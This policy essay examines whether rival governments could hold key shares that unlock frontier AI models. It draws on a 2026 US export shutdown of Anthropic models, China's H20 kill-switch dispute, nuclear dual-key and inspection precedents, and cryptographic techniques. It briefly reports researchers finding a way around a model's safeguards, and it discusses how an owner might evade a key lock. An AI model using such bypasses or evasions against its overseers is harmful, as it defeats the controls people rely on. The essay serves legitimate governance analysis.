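The government used an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can use such a letter to require a company to have an export licence from that moment on, without first consulting anyone or writing a general rule. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

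Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

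Both were hard to justify, because the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. It also turned a regulation about particular countries into a ban on all foreigners. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

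Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the method gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had turned up software flaws that weaker models could also find. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tested could do the same. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading.

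On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

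Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work, so not all of it was offered in exchange for lifting the ban. But the episode shows how someone who can switch off a model might use that power to bargain. A foreign key holder could ask a government for inspections, technical secrets or a trade concession before unlocking its model.

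Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France three days after the order. According to Newsday, President Emmanuel Macron promised more money for French AI and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned access off like a light switch. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington but also wanted Europe to catch up, The National (2026) reported.

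Politicians across the French political spectrum voiced alarm. Christakis quotes the conservative Bruno Retailleau warning that a nation dependent on others for its technology can find itself unplugged overnight, while the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Many of these politicians were possible presidential candidates with an electoral incentive to sound alarmed, so their words alone are weak evidence of what governments would do.

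The allies' requests are more informative. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) describes talks with Lutnick about letting selected countries or companies keep using the models. The European Union then sought a broader promise. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign a supply-chain declaration, with guaranteed access to American AI as the top request, and came home without even an informal guarantee.

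### Did Europe overreact?

Christakis and Reiners both think that Europeans misread the order. Christakis argues that the American government apparently wanted the models offline for everybody, but had no quick legal way to stop Americans from using an American model. It could use export controls immediately, but those apply only to foreigners. On this reading, the ban was on foreigners because of the legal tool the government chose, and Americans lost the models too. Reiners adds that a White House bent on coercing its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it than making its most profitable companies turn away customers.

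This is persuasive about motive but less reassuring about what could happen next time. As Christakis recognises, one government's decision, based on evidence it had not disclosed, took a frontier model away from the whole world. A hospital that loses a tool for finding security flaws is just as exposed whatever the government's motive. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that an administrative order can now withdraw any frontier model that people use through a commercial service, at any time and without notice. It adds that China could do something similar by restricting its own companies' future models.

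An accidental or well-meant shut-off may be a more realistic danger than a hostile one. Outsiders would hold keys partly to stop a model that looked unsafe. If American officials could act within days on a report that some of them later doubted, even a friendly foreign key holder, with less information, might make the same mistake.

The comparison is imperfect because European users depended on servers that an American company controlled, whereas under key custody the United States or China would have its own model on its own machines. The Commerce Department also needed legal authority over Anthropic, and the company could argue its case and a customer could go to court. A foreign key holder would need no such authority because it could lock a model by doing nothing, and an American court could not order a ministry in Beijing to release a key. The model's owner would have less legal protection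 than a European customer, but it would have the hardware and staff to look for a way around the lock.

American politicians do not object in principle to switching off AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji) describes recent proposals to require emergency shutdown systems, some of which would let officials order their use. Americans would control these switches. Control is contentious even within one country, since the Pentagon has claimed that a supplier could disable its model.

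Feldgoise and colleagues also point out that shutdown measures range from narrow to very broad. An operator can block one user's address or disconnect one chip without affecting anyone else. But withholding a key stops a hospital, a bank and an army along with whoever caused the alarm, just as the June order affected Americans it did not name. Separate keys for separate groups of machines would narrow the effect, but the outsiders would then have to know which machines served whom, and a defence ministry would not want to tell them.

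Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that a promise to use the key only in agreed circumstances would be enough, and they offer satellite navigation as an example. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou). National pride and commercial hopes were probably also reasons, but even allies of the United States were willing to pay heavily for a system that Washington could not turn off. A leading AI state already has its own models, so it can avoid the same dependence for free by keeping its keys.

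### China and the H20 chip

China raised the fear of a kill switch directly in 2025, over the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The United States blocked its sale in April and said in July that it would allow it again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called serious security problems with the chip, and asked for documents. The regulator noted that American legislators wanted exported chips to report their location. It also said that, according to American experts, NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

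NVIDIA denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to control them. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a post, which the company also published in Chinese, that the chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because a built-in weakness would eventually help hackers and hostile governments too. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

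The regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained such a switch. Over the following weeks, according to press reports, Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the chip, particularly for government work, and NVIDIA told suppliers to pause production. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for the Chinese market.

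Beijing may have had reasons besides security for discouraging H20 purchases. China wants its own chipmakers to grow, and the H20 was weaker than the chips NVIDIA sold elsewhere. According to press reports, Lutnick had also offended Chinese officials by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The security accusation might have been an excuse. But Chinese developers were short of computing power, so discouraging purchases hurt them. That makes the decision better evidence of security concerns than a speech about sovereignty would be.

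Both governments would know about a negotiated key, unlike the hidden switch that China suspected, and could plan for a refusal. Beijing might accept a declared, mutual arrangement while still objecting to a secret, one-sided one. But it would be agreeing to give foreigners a power that it had accused NVIDIA of secretly making possible, and it would have to trust that the hardware contained no second switch outside the treaty.

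Reber's argument also counts against key custody. Anyone who stole enough shares, or took over the service that releases the key, could lock or unlock the model. Spreading the shares among several governments makes theft harder but also gives attackers more targets.

### Britain's American missiles

Britain once accepted nuclear missiles on its own soil that it could not use without an American officer's key. In February 1958 it agreed to take 60 Thor missiles from the United States, each with a range of roughly 2,400 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow. The Royal Air Force operated them from bases in eastern England until 1963. Under the agreement, the two governments had to decide jointly to launch a missile. At each site a British officer held the key that began the launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. In the terms of the threshold scheme this was 2-of-2,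 so either government could block a launch.

Britain's position was very different from that of a leading AI state. It was the junior party, and it gave up no control that it already had. The United States supplied the missiles and kept ownership and custody of the warheads because American law did not allow the government to hand them over. Britain could either accept a missile with a foreign key or go without a missile of that kind for years, since its own, Blue Streak, was still in development.

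Britain put only part of its deterrent under the American key. It was also building its own nuclear bombs and the aircraft to carry them. For a while the air force loaded some of those aircraft with American bombs, which American personnel had to guard. This requirement slowed launches and kept the air force from dispersing the bombs to other airfields, and its long-range bombers switched to British bombs as these became available. Even a close ally preferred weapons without a foreign key once it could make enough of its own.

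The American side of the bargain is a better match for key custody. The United States, then the leading nuclear power, let British officers block the use of 60 of its own warheads. It did so because in 1958 it had no working missile that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, and Britain was much closer. It also kept its bombers and, soon, its long-range missiles outside the arrangement. This suggests that a leading state can accept a foreign veto over a small part of its power when it gets something valuable in return. The United States might, for example, let a host country hold a key to copies of a model in a data centre there, but a key to every copy of its best model would be a much larger concession.

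### Ways to weaken the switch

One way to address the fear of a shut-off is to make the arrangement mutual. If Washington and Beijing each held a share of the key to the other's models, neither could refuse to use it without risking a refusal in return. This would probably prevent casual abuse, because in ordinary times each government would lose more from having its own models shut off than it could gain by annoying the other.

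The threat works less well when one side depends more on its models than the other does. The United States has about five times China's AI computing capacity, according to the Paris Peace Forum, so it might lose more if both countries' models were shut off. As an example with invented numbers, the United States might lose 10 from a month without its models, and China 4. In peacetime China would have no reason to start a shut-off, because it would lose 4. In a war, where each side benefits from the other's losses, China would come out 6 ahead. Mutual key holding would therefore give the weakest protection in a war, the crisis that defence planners worry about most.

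Mutual holding would also fail to restrain a government that had secretly kept an unencrypted copy of its own model. That government could refuse to unlock its rival's model and lose nothing when the rival refused in turn. A party with no model to lose would be unrestrained as well. If Switzerland held a share but had no frontier model, nobody could retaliate against it in kind. This favours an arrangement with just two parties, in which either can block.

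Retaliation also can't deter a government that isn't thinking about who might retaliate. Europe already had something to withhold in June 2026, since chipmakers around the world need equipment from the Dutch company ASML. If Christakis is right about the American order, officials in Washington were thinking about a software flaw, not about Europe.

Mutual holding gives up some of the safety the keys are meant to provide. If Chinese officials had good reason to think an American model was dangerous, they would have to put their own models at risk to stop it, so they might let it run. The threat of retaliation discourages justified refusals as well as hostile ones. Someone who wants both countries to stop, as MIRI does, might not mind, because a round of retaliation would end with both models off.

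Another answer is to give outsiders only a start-up key, which can't stop a model that is already running. If they refused to release keys, the owner would still lose copies of the model, but gradually. Suppose faults, updates and moves to new machines force each copy to restart at random, once every 100 days on average. About 74% of the copies would still be running 30 days after the refusal began, 37% after 100 days and 14% after 200. An owner that saw a crisis coming could start extra copies beforehand. An enemy could speed up the losses by cutting the power to a data centre, because the copies running there couldn't restart without new keys.

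Outsiders who hold only a start-up key can't stop a model that turns out to be dangerous after it has started. This is a serious weakness, because people often discover what a model can do only by using it. A permission that expires would be a compromise. Suppose each permission lasts 30 days and the outsiders renew it every week. The owner would always have at least 23 days left, which is longer than the June shutdown lasted, so an outside power that acted on a similar false alarm would have time to change its mind before anybody lost access. But a dangerous model could also keep running for at least 23 days, and it might do harm within two.

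The remaining answer is an override that lets the owner open the model alone in an emergency, such as a complete key kept in a sealed vault. This removes the fear of a shut-off, but the outsiders no longer control anything, just as if the owner held five shares in the earlier example. If opening the vault set off an alarm abroad, other governments would at least learn that the owner had broken away from the arrangement and could respond with sanctions or threats, much as they would if inspectors found a forbidden training run.

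The vault could also delay releasing the key for, say, 72 hours to give the other governments time to object, but an owner under attack might not be able to wait that long. The alarm and the timer would also both sit on the owner's territory, where its engineers could work on them undisturbed. If they opened the vault undetected, the owner would have its model back while its rival still believed the model was locked.

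## Would using the key reveal secrets?

Outside key holders could learn a good deal about a model even if they never refused to unlock it. If enough of them worked together and obtained the encrypted weights, they could decrypt them. The attestation reports they check before releasing the key could reveal what software and chips the owner uses. Requests for the key would show when the owner was starting its models and on how many machines.

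### The weights

Key holders don't need the encrypted file to do their job, so the owner can keep it from them. The owner can also set the threshold above the number of outsiders, as in the earlier table, so that even if all the outsiders conspired, they would have to steal one of the owner's shares. With both precautions, the weights are probably safer than anything else the arrangement involves.

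A spy who copies the encrypted model today could decrypt it with a key obtained years later. Even if the owner re-encrypts the model under a new key, the old key will still open the stolen copy. The owner therefore has to rely on the key holders' security for as long as the model is worth stealing, which may be only a few years if newer models soon overtake it.

Key holders can make a gradual theft harder by regularly replacing their shares without changing the key, so that a thief has to steal enough shares between one replacement and the next. The earlier example hid the key 7 in the curve y = 7 + 2x + x². Adding a curve that crosses the vertical axis at zero, such as y = 3x + x², gives y = 7 + 5x + 2x², which still hides 7. The first three parties' points change from (1, 10), (2, 15) and (3, 22) to (1, 14), (2, 25) and (3, 40). A thief who combined the first party's old point with the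 other two parties' new ones would get −5 instead of 7. Replacing shares helps only if the holders destroy their old ones, and holders who meant to collude would keep them.

### The software and the chips

An attestation report usually identifies a program by its fingerprint, a short number computed from the code. Nobody can reconstruct the program from its fingerprint, but they also can't tell from it whether the program is safe. Someone therefore has to read the code before approving it, because an approved program could export the weights, as in the Agentic AI Foundation's example.

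The code that runs a frontier model contains valuable secrets. It shows how the developer divides the model among chips and which shortcuts reduce the computing needed for each answer, and it often reveals the model's internal layout. A rival could copy these methods without seeing the weights. The owner could let foreign reviewers read the code only in a guarded room, then send the key holders only fingerprints of it. But every update would need another review, and the reviewers would remember what they had read.

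If a hardware report lists an outdated version of some component, the key holder learns which machines have a known weakness. NVIDIA gives each H100 its own identity key, so the key holder could also recognise the same chip each time it sent a report. Over several months, the key holder could estimate how many chips the owner had, which ones worked together and how quickly the owner replaced them.

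### The pattern of requests

Even a sparse log of key releases, like the one NVIDIA requires, can reveal a lot. The entries below are invented.

| Time | Chips | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March, 10:00 | 64 | M-9 |
| Monday 9 March, 10:00 | 500 | M-9 |
| Monday 16 March, 10:00 | 20,000 | M-9 |
| Saturday 4 April, 02:10 | 12,000 | M-4 |

Suppose M-9 had never appeared in the log before March. The first three entries look like a test, a larger trial and a general release, so a rival could guess, before any announcement, that a new model was going into wide use. M-4 is an older model that normally starts on about 400 chips on weekday mornings. If its requests had risen during a naval exercise the previous autumn, the rival might suspect that the armed forces used it. A jump to 12,000 chips soon after 2 a.m. on a Saturday would then look like preparation for an operation.

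The log doesn't show who used the model, what they asked it, what answers they got, or whether the chips did any work once they had started. The April entry could equally come from a drill, a move to new machines or a restart after a power cut.

Some more invented numbers show how much the entry would help an intelligence analyst. Suppose the armed forces prepare an operation on 1% of nights, and a jump like this appears on 80% of those nights and 2% of all others. In 1,000 nights there would be about 8 jumps before operations and 20 for other reasons, so about 29% of jumps would precede an operation. A jump alone would be weak evidence, but if the analyst also saw warships leaving port, and this was independently ten times as likely before an operation as at other times, the probability of an operation would rise to about 80%.

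Rivals can already photograph data centres from space, and companies announce their commercial models, so the log would add most to rivals' knowledge of models that a government never mentions. These probably include the ones its armed forces use. A government that knew its rival was watching could also send false requests to hide a real surge or fake one.

How much a key reveals depends heavily on its type. A recovery key produces no log in ordinary use. A start-up key shows when copies start, but not how heavily people use them afterwards. A key that the outsiders renew every week gives them a weekly count of the machines running each model. So renewable permission, which reduced the fear of a sudden shut-off, would leak more than a start-up key.

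### American intelligence and the UN inspectors in Iraq

The United States has used an international inspectorate to collect intelligence before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. American intelligence agencies helped UNSCOM and collected more intelligence than it needed.

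In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Washington Post reported that the Americans gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Before that, Time reported, inspectors had carried Israeli-supplied scanners around Iraq in backpacks, until their superiors began to worry in late 1997 that the Iraqis would search them. The Irish Times' *UN must \`act firmly' on US spy charges* relayed a newspaper report that by 1998 a device was sending intercepts by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of them back.

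Accounts differ on what the Americans did with the rest. Newspapers citing sources in the UN secretary-general's office reported that it had helped them choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman denied that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had served to undermine the Iraqi regime.

The Washington Post reported a more serious allegation on 2 March 1999, citing unnamed officials. It said American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM had installed the equipment in 1996 to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike the operation Washington had confirmed, this one was reportedly carried out without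 UNSCOM's knowledge and was unrelated to banned weapons. The White House would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known, and UNSCOM's current and former heads both denied knowing about it.

If the report was right, Iraq's consent to the cameras gave it no protection against the antennas. A leading AI state would have the same worry about any equipment that a foreign key holder installed in its data centres. But the confirmed operation may be the more useful warning, because it didn't require deceiving UNSCOM. American officials blamed Iraq, arguing that the same organisations hid the weapons and guarded the regime. A data centre might similarly run a treaty-limited model for both companies and the armed forces, so a key holder watching for violations would see signs of military activity without looking for them.

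Iraq had lost a war and accepted inspections under heavy pressure, while the United States or China could refuse equipment that it didn't trust. A UN review panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. An international key holder could also hire its own staff, but that would do little about a secret bug in the equipment or a member government that demanded a copy of the log.

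### Industrial espionage and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Thirty years before the UNSCOM scandal, several rich countries without nuclear weapons feared that the IAEA inspectors allowed into their plants under the NPT would spy for commercial competitors. Goldschmidt, in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, names Japan and West Germany as the main countries to raise this concern. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, also mentions Spain, and quotes a Swiss appeal for equal inspections to keep competition fair. The United States and Britain responded in 1967 by offering to let inspectors into their own civil plants. West Germany also wanted limits on what inspectors could see.

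In April 1967 Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, argued in parliament that inspections need not expose production secrets if inspectors tracked the nuclear material as it passed certain "strategic points" and used automatic instruments as far as possible. Researchers at Karlsruhe worked on the technique, and the preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the principle. Between June 1970 and March 1971 a committee of about fifty countries turned the principle into a model inspection agreement.

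A strategic point is a place in a plant where inspectors can measure or watch nuclear material. Together, a plant's strategic points let inspectors learn everything they need. Officials choose them in advance, based on the plant's design. Myron Kratzer, an American negotiator whose account appeared alongside Ungerer's in *Safeguards* (1971), explained that inspectors would normally visit only these points, which made them less likely to pick up commercial information.

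The method works because uranium that enters a plant must either leave or add to the stock inside. If 1,000 kilograms enter in a month, 980 leave and the stock grows by 19, then 1 kilogram is missing. An inspector can discover this without seeing the plant's machinery. The inspector does learn how much the plant produces, just as a key holder learns how many chips a model runs on.

The model agreement contained other protections. It limited how many days inspectors could spend at a plant, and each government had to approve the inspectors the IAEA sent. The IAEA also had to "take every precaution" to protect commercial secrets (quoted in Nuclear Policy 101, 2025).

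Even this didn't immediately satisfy the countries with most to lose. David Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, writes in a history of the agency that Japan at first wanted inspectors to check only that the government was running its own controls, not whether the results were right. Japan and five members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, refused to ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspections they would face. The five ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. They had to accept independent measurements, but won special agreements that gave their own inspection systems a larger role.

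There is little evidence that the fear of industrial espionage came true. Ungerer, the West German delegate, thought in 1971 that the model agreement had largely removed the fear, but few inspectors had yet worked under the new rules. In 1975 the treaty's members declared that inspections had not hampered anyone's economic or technological development. This declaration, which Shaker reports, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the countries that had complained most were not yet under the new system. The agreements with Euratom and Japan took effect only in 1977.

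Better evidence came twenty years later, in 1997, when the IAEA adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Fischer (IAEA Bulletin, 1997) saw far less mistrust of the protocol than there had been of the original agreement, and encouraging signs from Europe and Japan. Governments that had lost valuable secrets to inspectors would probably have resisted harder. There seems to be no well-documented case of an IAEA inspector stealing a company's secrets, though careful theft would be hard to detect.

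Suspicions about military and political spying lasted longer. In *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), von Baeckmann noted a concern that spies might use inspections to prepare a terrorist or military attack. In 2012, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA accused the United States and other Western countries of wanting "intelligence-driven safeguards" to get into other states' national security affairs. The ambassador was defending a government under investigation, but the Carnegie Endowment (2012) observed that the leak behind the dispute had happened in just the way critics of such inspections feared.

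The limits on inspectors also had a drawback. According to Fischer, the system encouraged a preoccupation with small discrepancies at declared plants, which distracted attention from the secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea. Key custody could have the same weakness, since a log that revealed very little about declared machines would not show whether an unencrypted copy was running somewhere else.

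### What American law demands before inspectors arrive

The United States accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily, and Congress has set precautions for them. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code contains rules from December 2006 for inspections under the Additional Protocol. Citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism may not take part. American government staff must accompany inspectors at all times. At least every five years, the president must have officials assess whether foreign intelligence services could exploit the inspections or whether sites are vulnerable in other ways.

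The president must also send Congress the list of sites at least 60 days before declaring any to the IAEA, and certify by then that every agency with a security interest in a site has examined it. Inspectors may not receive classified information, and the most sensitive military and nuclear sites stay off the list.

The rules on environmental sampling are the closest parallel to key requests. Inspectors can tell from traces of dust what materials people have handled in a building, even if they see nothing else there. The law therefore forbids such sampling in the United States unless the president reports that it would help the IAEA detect secret activities in countries without nuclear weapons, and that it would not expose anything of direct national security significance. Setting a good example for other countries doesn't count as helping. Congress evidently understood that traces can reveal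 secrets, and a log of key requests is also a kind of trace.

A leading state that takes such care with occasional visitors would presumably want at least as much protection from a permanent key holder, but some of that protection would be hard to provide. Escorts who steer inspectors away from locked doors couldn't supervise an analyst reading a log in Beijing. The ban on inspectors from countries on the terrorism list doesn't cover China. Washington can object to individual inspectors, but it couldn't keep Chinese officials out if China held the key. Reviews every five years suit buildings whose secrets change slowly, but a rival could keep a log indefinitely and reanalyse it whenever its methods improved.

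### Proving only that a rule was met

One technical reply is to reveal less to the key holder in each attestation. A trusted processor inside the owner's data centre could check the full report against the agreed rules and send out only a signed "yes". The extra processor in the 2025 flexHEG design could do this. Chips can also sign as members of a group, so a key holder can confirm that an approved chip signed the report without learning which one. The standard for security chips in ordinary computers has long included such a method.

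Nuclear inspectors have used the same idea. Von Baeckmann describes a "yes/no" measurement developed at a British enrichment plant to check whether highly enriched uranium was flowing through the pipes. At such plants, the IAEA measures most of the uranium outside the area that holds the secret machinery, and checks inside only for highly enriched uranium.

Attestation that returns only a yes or no hides the software version and the chip's identity from the key holder, who can still count the requests and see when each one arrives. Someone must also still review the code and approve it beforehand. Companies already use ordinary attestation to protect commercial models, but the 2026 trial of the Weight Custody Manifest was far smaller than a frontier deployment. Nobody appears to have shown a yes-or-no version working between rival states on tens of thousands of chips.

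### Blinded and batched requests

Blinding lets a key holder unlock something without seeing what it is. A toy example uses remainders after division by 33. Anyone can lock a number by cubing it and taking the remainder, but only the key holder knows that raising the result to the seventh power unlocks it. If the model's key is 4, its locked form is 31, because 4³ is 64, and 64 divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 31.

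The owner doesn't send 31, which the key holder might recognise. It picks a random number, say 5, and locks that too, giving 26. It multiplies 31 by 26, which leaves 14, and sends the 14. The key holder raises 14 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 20. The owner divides by its random 5 and gets the model's key, 4. Had the owner picked 7 instead, the key holder would have received 7 and returned 28, so the two requests would look unrelated. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and here the division would have to happen inside the protected chip.)

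In the invented log, blinding would remove the column that names the model but leave the times and the number of requests. Blinding would also stop the key holder from refusing one dangerous model while allowing others, unless each class of models had its own lock, which would reveal the class to the key holder.

The owner could hide the timing by batching its requests, asking for the same number of permissions every Monday whether it needed them or not. Suppose it normally starts 5,000 chips a week but might need 20,000 in a crisis. To hide the crisis, it would have to request 20,000 every week, leaving 15,000 spare permissions in a normal week. The outsiders would then have much less control, because the owner could use the spare permissions for a purpose they would have refused. And if a crisis called for 25,000, the larger request would stand out even more than it would without batching.

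The overhead of both methods depends on the number of requests and hardly at all on the size of the model, so scale should not be a serious obstacle. Apple and Cloudflare already use a related form of blinding to let websites check that a visitor's device is genuine without identifying it. Combining it with attestation for a frontier model is a separate engineering task, and no one seems to have demonstrated it publicly.

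### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An owner could use one to prove that its software was on the approved list without saying which program it was, or that its requests were below a monthly limit without giving the total. Proving statements this simple takes little computation. The key holder would still see when each proof arrived.

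It is much harder to prove something about the model's own calculations, such as that an approved set of weights produced a particular answer. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A good chip can run that pass in about a second. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, took just under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. Frontier models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights and make a new pass for nearly every word they write, so neither system is close to being fast enough to check them continuously.

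A proof also covers only the numbers someone feeds into it. The owner could break the rules in an undeclared data centre and still prove that its declared machines had followed them.

### Putting the key holder in a box

The outsiders could instead place their key shares in sealed equipment that applied the agreed rules automatically. Foreign officials would never see a request. They might receive only one message a day, always at noon and the same length, saying whether the equipment had detected a violation. A daily yes or no carries at most 365 bits a year, far too little to smuggle out a model. But it could still carry a prearranged warning if someone had secretly programmed the equipment to send a false "yes" on the day of a military surge.

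The antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's equipment explain why the owner would want to look inside the key holder's equipment. Suppose the key holder supplied 20 identical boxes, and the owner installed one at random and took the other 19 apart. If one box contained a hidden transmitter, the owner's engineers would have a 95% chance of opening that box, although they would still have to recognise the transmitter. The key holder, in turn, would worry that the owner might open the installed box and copy the key share inside.

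Banks have long kept keys in tamper-resistant equipment, so the basic technique works at commercial scale. Protecting the equipment from a government is harder, because Sakurai's point about who guards the machine applies here too. If the equipment were in the owner's data centre, the state it was supposed to restrain would be guarding it. If it were abroad, the owner would have to send its requests out of the country, where its rival could record the traffic without opening the equipment.

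## Would outside keys cost a state its military options?

Armed forces already use frontier models. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the agencies' terms of use let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude. The American military has also confirmed using AI in the conflict with Iran, with humans making the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

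An outside key holder could deny the armed forces use of a model in the middle of an operation. It could also take two days to answer a request that was needed within an hour, or agree only if the owner promised not to use the model for targeting. The key holder couldn't tell from its log whether the owner was keeping that promise, but it could demand an inspection before the next renewal.

A government that obeyed the rules would bear all these risks alone if a rival had secretly kept an unencrypted copy of its own model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 10 from an agreement both sides keep and loses 50 if its rival cheats. If the chance of cheating is one in six, the expected gain (10 × 5/6) equals the expected loss (50 × 1/6), so the country should sign only if it thinks the chance is lower than that.

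A state that cheated by hiding a copy of its model would gain only a limited advantage. The copy fits on a few disks, but running it for a whole army takes many chips, which inspectors have a good chance of noticing. The copy would probably be most useful for work that needs few chips, such as preparing a cyberattack on a handful of targets.

### A weapon in reserve and a tool in daily use

Governments have accepted a second key on nuclear weapons, as Britain and the United States did with the Thor missiles. But a nuclear missile deters an enemy without being fired, and years can pass in which neither government needs the other's consent to fire it. A state would get no benefit from a locked model until the outside keyholder unlocked it.

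Frequent use also gives the arrangement more chances to fail. Suppose outsiders refuse, or fail to answer, one request in a thousand. A state that tries to fire a missile once in fifty years would almost certainly get the second key. A state that needs new permission every week to use its model would make 52 requests a year, with about a 5% chance of at least one failure in the first year and a 41% chance over ten years.

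A single refusal to launch could matter far more than a missed renewal, so frequency is only part of the burden. But each renewal also gives the key holder a chance to ask for something. Officers who plan with a model every day may also lose the habit of planning without it, which would make later threats to withhold the key more effective.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The closest evidence of how American leaders view this kind of dependence comes from a dispute with Anthropic, one of their own suppliers. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the Pentagon's work. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

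That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

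In a court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Pentagon said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which the Pentagon called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about who would decide which uses to allow.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national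 security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign companies.

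Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. The California court found no other evidence of such a demand.

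Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The executive's question made Michael worry that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

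Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. The two restrictions existed only in writing. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the weights or shut the model down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it.

At a hearing on 24 March, the government conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without permission, though an audit was under way, according to S&P Global. The government's lawyer argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future updates.

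### Two courts, two answers

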